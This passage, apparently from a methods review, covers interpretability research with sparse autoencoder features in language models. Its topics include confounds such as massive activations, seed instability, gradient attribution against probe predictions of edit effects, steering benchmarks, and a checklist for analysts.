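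The researchers examined 248 of the features that had not responded. A language model proposed what each feature detects, then wrote ordinary texts that should activate it and reworded reasoning texts so that they shouldn't. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict enough that few features of any kind might pass, since the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature had to survive rewording. The study also doesn't rule out that many features represent reasoning together. But it shows that a large, statistically solid gap in a feature's activation between two kinds of text is weak evidence of which difference between them the feature detects.

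### Massive activations

Token position can be a confound because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of an activation, often at the first token. They can make almost all the variation in a layer's activations lie along one direction, the first principal component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

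An SAE can reconstruct such a large component with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. Top-k SAE training doesn't favor either solution, so each run finds a different set of features. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so these features rank highest when features are ranked by how much their removal raises the model's loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

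Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an SAE that is already trained, dropping every feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction also works, and excludes only 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features.

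Selecting features by how well they predict a label seems much less vulnerable to the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan chose the 20 features with the highest mutual information for each of four text-classification tasks, repeating the selection and scaling inside each fold. In all eight models, removing the dominant direction changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest changes on a single task were −2.4 and +3.1 points. Using only the dominant direction to classify the texts gave an average accuracy of just 38% to 40%, lower than using 20 random features.

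Those tasks concerned sentiment, emotion and news topics, which have little to do with token position. A metric recorded for each token is more likely to be confounded by position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant direction explained 32% of the variance in the model's prediction error on individual tokens. Across the models, the dominant direction also explained 17% to 26% of the variance in (log) position. A search for features that predict token-level loss could therefore return features that mostly mark the start of a text.

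Averaging over tokens can turn a feature that is active only at the first token into a measure of prompt length. If its value there is 300, its mean is 10 on a 30-token prompt and 3 on a 100-token prompt. It would then predict anything that depends on prompt length.

Excluding the first token often reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance. The share fell from 97% to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B, so the analyst should measure it again after excluding the token.

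### Selections that change with the sample

Even a feature with a real relationship to the metric may appear on the list only because of a few examples. Bootstrapping shows how much the selection depends on the sample. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, and repeats the whole selection. After a few hundred rounds, each feature has an inclusion rate, the share of rounds in which it was selected.

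In the small example, a probe on A and C needs D only when both H4 and L4 are present. The chance that a bootstrap sample of the eight prompts contains both is

1 − 2(7/8)⁸ + (6/8)⁸ = 0.41

so a probe that adds D only when necessary would select it in at most 41% of rounds.

An L1 probe selects almost arbitrarily between near-duplicate features, so their individual inclusion rates can make a stable selection look unstable. Two such features might have rates of 52% and 46%, even though at least one of them appears in 98% of rounds. Grouping correlated features before counting shows the stability of the group. Repeating the process with several penalties shows whether a feature's selection depends on one setting, much as the persistence ranking of Feldman and colleagues shows whether it depends on the number of candidates.

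A feature can have a high inclusion rate because of a chance correlation. Every bootstrap sample comes from the same examples, so a feature that happens to correlate at 0.6 with the property in 40 prompts will keep being selected. Running the bootstrap on shuffled labels shows how high inclusion rates can get by chance.

The analyst should resample whole documents when the data contain many tokens from each one, because those tokens are not independent. If there are N tokens in total, with T from each document, the effective sample size for a correlation is roughly

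N / (1 + (T − 1) ρ_z ρ_y)

where ρ_z is the correlation between the feature's values on two tokens from the same document, and ρ_y is the same for the metric. With 1,000 tokens from each of 100 documents, ρ_z = 0.2 and ρ_y = 0.25, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 2,000 independent ones. The largest chance correlation among 16,384 features is then about 0.10 instead of 0.014. Delisle and Tan accordingly resampled their 75 ranking articles, not individual tokens, when they calculated confidence intervals.

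### Features that change with the SAE's training seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs for Llama 3 8B trained with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear when an SAE is retrained from different starting weights. They trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if at least one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the feature's decoder direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features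 reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%.

The SAE design mattered more. With the original L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. The 30% and 75% figures come from different models, training data and matching rules, so they aren't evidence that SAEs became more stable between 2025 and 2026.

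Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Removing many of them barely affected the reconstruction. Together, however, they covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE, so they are not pure noise. For example, when several features lie in one plane, other directions in that plane can replace them. In artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, the matching SAE features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while features outside the plane reappeared almost always. If a metric depends on such a plane, probes on two SAEs might predict it equally well from features with different descriptions.

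The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on 5 million, 50 million and 500 million tokens. Single-feature probes had similar accuracy on all of them. But only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token SAE, and 29% in the 50-million-token SAE, matched features in the 500-million-token SAE under a strict one-to-one comparison of encoder and decoder directions. A good sparse-probing score therefore doesn't mean that another SAE would yield the same list of features.

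The score is also too noisy to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin calculates that two single runs of SAEBench's original test at k = 1 must differ by about 3.5 percentage points before the difference is reliable. When he trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, a different variant scored best on this test with each seed.

Better training may make SAE features more consistent between random seeds. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for the best sparse code of each activation. Compared with the average of six SAE designs, their method raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% for decoder directions and 35.9% for feature values. In their artificial data, methods with higher agreement also recovered more of the true features. In real models, agreement is only indirect evidence that a method has found the true features, because nobody knows what they are.

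An analyst who has a second SAE for the same layer can repeat the selection with it and match features between the two lists by decoder cosine or by how strongly their values correlate on the same texts. If the SAE comes with only one seed, as many downloaded SAEs do, the analyst can instead label new texts for the concept and test whether the label predicts the property without the feature, as in the headline example of Peng and colleagues. A concept that passes this test doesn't depend on the SAE that suggested it.

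### A checklist

1. Decide what counts as an independent example, such as a document or a question, and split the data by that unit. Set the test data aside.
2. Record length, topic, format and token position. Leave out the first token and special tokens unless the metric concerns them, and check whether one direction still dominates the activations.
3. Match or stratify the groups on the confounds that matter for the question, and score a probe that uses only those confounds.
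4. Rank, scale and select features using only the training part of each fold.
5. Run the whole procedure on shuffled labels, shuffling within strata and keeping documents together. Stop if the real labels do no better.
6. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate before looking at the list, and cut the list there.
7. Bootstrap whole documents, repeat the selection for several penalties, and record inclusion rates for groups of correlated features.
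8. Run the same selection on an SAE with a random encoder and, if possible, on one trained with another seed.
9. Read what remains, and test each description on texts that share the feature's typical words but not the supposed concept.
10. Score the final list once on the test data.

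## Whether changing a selected feature changes the property

A feature can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on the property when an analyst removes or amplifies it. Suppose a feature fires on questions about obscure places, which the model answers badly because it never learned the facts. The feature predicts errors, but removing it won't supply the facts. In other cases, the layers after the SAE may barely use the feature's direction, or they may get the same information from other features or tokens.

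### Two predictions of an edit's effect

Guo and colleagues compare two ways of predicting an edit's effect, one using the model's gradients and the other using a probe fitted to recorded data.

Let H be the activations at one layer for every token of a prompt except the first. The later layers turn H into an output F(H), which in their experiments is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to H. Steering adds the same multiple of feature j's decoder direction d_j at the last token of every prompt. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, z_j d_j, at every token, so the size of the edit depends on the feature's activation z_j.

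The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of H increases. Multiplying it by the edit gives a first-order prediction for one prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the intervention attribution:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

If the output rises by 0.02 for each unit along d_j, and ablation removes 5 units, the predicted change is −0.1. Gradients take much less compute than ablations. Ablating each of 16,000 features on 1,000 prompts takes 16 million runs of the model, whereas computing the gradients for every feature takes 1,000 backward passes.

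The probe's prediction starts from the feature's score at the last token, q = d_j · h, where h is that token's activation. A linear regression of the recorded output Y on q has the slope

β = cov(q, Y) / var(q)

and the change that the probe implies is

ρ(Δ) = β × (average change that the edit makes to q)

A difference in means or a correlation is such a slope multiplied by a scaling factor, so ranking features by either one uses the same kind of evidence as this probe.

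### Directions that the data never vary along

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the three recorded prompts have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) with outputs 0, 1 and 2. The second coordinate never varies, so the data fit all three of these functions perfectly:

F = x₁

F = x₁ + 5x₂

F = x₁ − 5x₂

A feature with the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.6x₁ on these prompts, so it correlates perfectly with the output, and the probe's slope is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Steering by one unit adds 0.6 to the first coordinate and 0.8 to the second. The probe implies that this changes the output by about +1.67, but the actual change is +0.6, +4.6 or −3.4, depending on which function the model computes. A gradient can identify the right function because it is computed from the model itself, while statistics calculated from the three prompts cannot, because the recorded numbers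 are the same in each case.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit points even partly outside the directions along which the recorded activations differ, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the analyst has other grounds for ruling out an extra slope outside those directions.

The experiments compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in each evaluation group. Eleven points can differ along at most ten independent directions, while one token's activation in the models tested has between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Typically, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. This figure is specific to the sample, since a larger one would cover more directions. Even a sample that covered every direction wouldn't ensure that the slope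 of a one-feature probe was correct.

### Where the probe goes wrong

The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The term s, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual, comes from curvature in F. Suppose the activation x is a single number, equal to −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and F = x³. The line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. A small increase in x therefore raises the output about three times as much as the probe implies. The term is zero if F is a straight line, or if the activations follow a normal distribution with some variation in every direction.

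The omitted-variable term c arises when the probe's score correlates with something the edit doesn't change. Suppose the activation is two numbers that are always equal, and the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number has a slope of 1, but changing that number has no effect. With SAE features, the unedited part could be another feature that fires on the same text, or the same information at another token. This duplication also lets a refitted probe recover after an ablation.

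The edit-gradient covariance e arises when an edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive to it. Suppose x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, F = x²/4, and ablation sets x to zero. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so their product is −0.5. But on each prompt, the edit times the gradient is 0 when x is 0 and −2 × 1 = −2 when x is 2, so the average of the products is −1. The covariance can be large when ablating features that fire rarely. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt.

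In the same example, setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the true average change is −0.5. The probe predicts this correctly, but the attribution gives a change twice as large because it uses the slope at the starting point, and the curve flattens as x falls. Attribution is therefore a good guide to small edits but has to be checked for large ones.

### Testing both predictions on four models

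Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at one layer. Their 11 tasks included recalling capitals, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. Most of the features came from FDFI, a method that scores features from recorded data and accounts for correlations between them.

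For steering, the typical attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope. Noise in the estimated slopes doesn't explain this, because simulations in which the attribution and the slope were truly equal gave typical ratios of 7% to 23%. The curvature and omitted-variable terms were each typically about 40% to 90% as large as the slope.

The researchers then tested steering on 380 feature-task pairs chosen for their large probe slopes. With very small steps, the attribution always had the right sign and almost exactly the right size, while the typical probe slope was 130 to 400 times too large. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the attribution's accuracy here mainly confirms that the gradients are correct. When the steps were as large as each feature's highest recorded value, the attribution still had the right sign in 93% to 98% of cases. At five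 times that size, the attribution was off by more than half for most of the FDFI features.

Ablating one feature at a time gave the clearest comparison. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored worse than guessing because it reads only the last token and so often predicts zero, which counts as a miss. Most of its misses were zeros rather than predictions of the wrong sign.

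Averaging the probe's input over all the tokens nearly eliminated these missing predictions, but the attribution was still typically 6% to 30% of the change the probe implied. The two differed in sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

Gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect better than its size. Within a task, predicted and measured effects had an average correlation of 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. For the prompt about Turkey, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 standard deviations for the feature ranked first by FDFI and 0.224 for the feature ranked 23rd. The measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

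The researchers also tested whether gradients select better features. For each task, they used each of several rules to select up to ten features, then ablated each rule's full set on prompts they hadn't used for selection. The table gives the average size of the change in the correct answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
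|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Mean gap | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 |

Attribution beat correlation and probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. It beat the mean gap in 24, but that advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Its advantage over FDFI was not significant even before that correction. Probe slope probably did so badly because it ranks features that rarely fire highly, and ablating those features changes little.

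The comparison also favours attribution for a reason largely unrelated to causal information. The attribution rule selected the set of features with the largest total predicted effect, so it tended to select features that push the answer in the same direction. The mean-gap rule selected the features with the largest gaps of either sign, and their effects can partly cancel when all of them are removed. Ablating the high and low lists separately avoids some of this cancellation.

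### Input and output features

Some features mainly respond to what is in the text, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call these input features and output features, and score each feature on both roles.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among these 20. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the likeliest of the 20 tokens. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

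P = (1 − r/V) p

and the output score is the increase in P that the amplification causes. It takes one extra run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both. In the middle layers, both scores were low.

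One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", so the feature does affect the output, but it doesn't make the model write about the concept in its label. By contrast, moderately amplifying a layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, even though the feature's input score was zero.

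Ranking features by mean gap favors any that activate on the relevant text, so features that predict errors may well be input features for difficult topics. But a low output score doesn't show that a feature has no effect on accuracy, because the score covers only 20 tokens and a feature could affect accuracy without promoting any fixed set of words.

### AxBench and the replies to it

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model towards the concept. Difference-in-means directions beat SAE features at detection. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

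SAE features steered poorly too. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the test on Gemma 2 9B and removed features with low output scores. The table compares their results with those AxBench reported. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples of each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
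| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they applied the filter. In their rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher score before filtering. The filter also removes concepts whose features fail it, so the filtered average seems to cover easier concepts than the other methods' averages.

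In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had already given to Stack Exchange posts, whereas AxBench used automatic descriptions. They treated each feature as a probe that predicts a tag if the feature fires on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They matched features to tags by an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is, removed features with low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs.

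With features selected and labelled this way, SAEs came close to LoRA's steering score on AxBench but stayed below prompting. Better labels may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers also chose the steering strength separately for each feature and kept only concepts that had a well-matched feature. Even without the output-score filter, many of the features that best predicted a tag also steered the model towards it, which is evidence against a sharp divide between prediction and control. But these tags name topics, and it is easier for a model to write about a topic on demand than to have a property such as accuracy on demand.

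Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each one's interpretability by how well descriptions of its features predicted where they fire. The rank correlation with the AxBench steering score was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a random pair also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

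They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the steering score by an average of 52.5% compared with selecting features by output score, and the steering score's correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The procedure tries several groups of features and keeps the best group for each SAE, which may inflate the gain. The comparison is also between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show how a feature's clarity relates to its own effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect the features with the clearest descriptions to be the best ones to edit.

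### Effects that change with the context

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded each removal's effect on the scores of all possible next tokens as a vector with one number per token. If the vectors from different contexts point in nearly the same direction, the feature has one consistent effect.

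One study examined three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. One group of features was selected for firing on nearly every correct example of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of these 239 selections had one consistent effect. Another group helped represent which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough usable contexts to analyse, only 25 had one consistent effect, while about 19% had effects that mostly stayed within a few directions.

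Features without a consistent direction can still have a large effect. In one SAE, removing nine features together cut accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

These results are consistent with each other if a copying feature promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effect on the vocabulary differs between the prompts, but in both it raises the probability of the correct answer. An analyst studying accuracy should therefore measure the effect on each prompt's correct answer, not on a fixed list of words. A feature that raises accuracy on some prompts and lowers it on others may have an average attribution near zero, so the values for individual prompts are worth plotting.

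### When steering contradicts the label

A single steering test can seem to confirm a feature's label even when the label misses the feature's main effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) ranked features by how much their mean activation differed between groups of model outputs. They labelled some of the top features from the texts that activated them most, then steered these features at several strengths in both directions. They compared the results with steering several features together and with steering along random directions.

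One feature in Gemma 2 2B was labeled as representing disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. Steering against it on three introspective questions lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest, but raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as before, so the shift wasn't a sign that the output had broken down. An analyst who counted only disclaimers would have missed this larger change.

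Steering a feature with a similar label in Qwen3 1.7B gave a less clear result. Disclaimers became rarer at both extremes of steering, and at one intermediate strength a contemplative voice often replaced them. The answers at that strength passed a standard check for degenerate text, but only 12 of 96 were varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind. The evidence for a clean switch therefore comes from one feature in one model. The standard check may also miss repetitive text in other steering experiments.

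Steering several features together can also have effects that steering one doesn't. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting produced meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs, sometimes filling the layout of a recipe with them. The codes appeared in only 6 of 2,400 outputs with random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount, and in none of 360 outputs with five other sets of three features. Suppressing one feature hard enough to cause a similar distortion produced the codes in 1 of 90 outputs, but 90 outputs are too few to rule out that the strength of the edit explains part of the difference.

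### From a ranked list to a tested effect

Prediction is a good way to shortlist features to test, since it finds features that correlate with the property in real text. The analyst can take the top features by scaled mean gap and add those that a sparse probe selects. It also makes sense to add the features with the largest gradient attributions, because gradients can be computed for the whole dictionary with little extra compute. Some of these features will predict the property poorly but affect it strongly.

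The next step is to rank the shortlist by attribution, which requires an output with a usable gradient. Accuracy doesn't have one, because a small edit usually leaves the chosen answer unchanged. The analyst could instead use the log-probability of the correct answer, or its margin over the strongest wrong answer, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did. For refusals, the analyst could use the difference in log-probability between a typical refusal and the start of a helpful reply. The gradient calculation should match the planned edit, so for an ablation it needs the feature's values at every token the ablation will change.

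The last step is to edit the selected features on prompts that were not used to select or rank them. Ablating fifty features one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes 50,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. The analyst should keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation and compare each feature's effect with that of random features that fire about as often and as strongly. When steering, the analyst should try several strengths in both directions, include unrelated prompts, and check the output for repetitive text. Ablating related features together also helps, in case one makes up for the loss of another.

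The analyst should finish by measuring the property itself. For example, if removing a feature lowers the correct answer's log-probability but doesn't change accuracy, the analyst has shown that the feature affects the model's confidence, but not that it causes errors.
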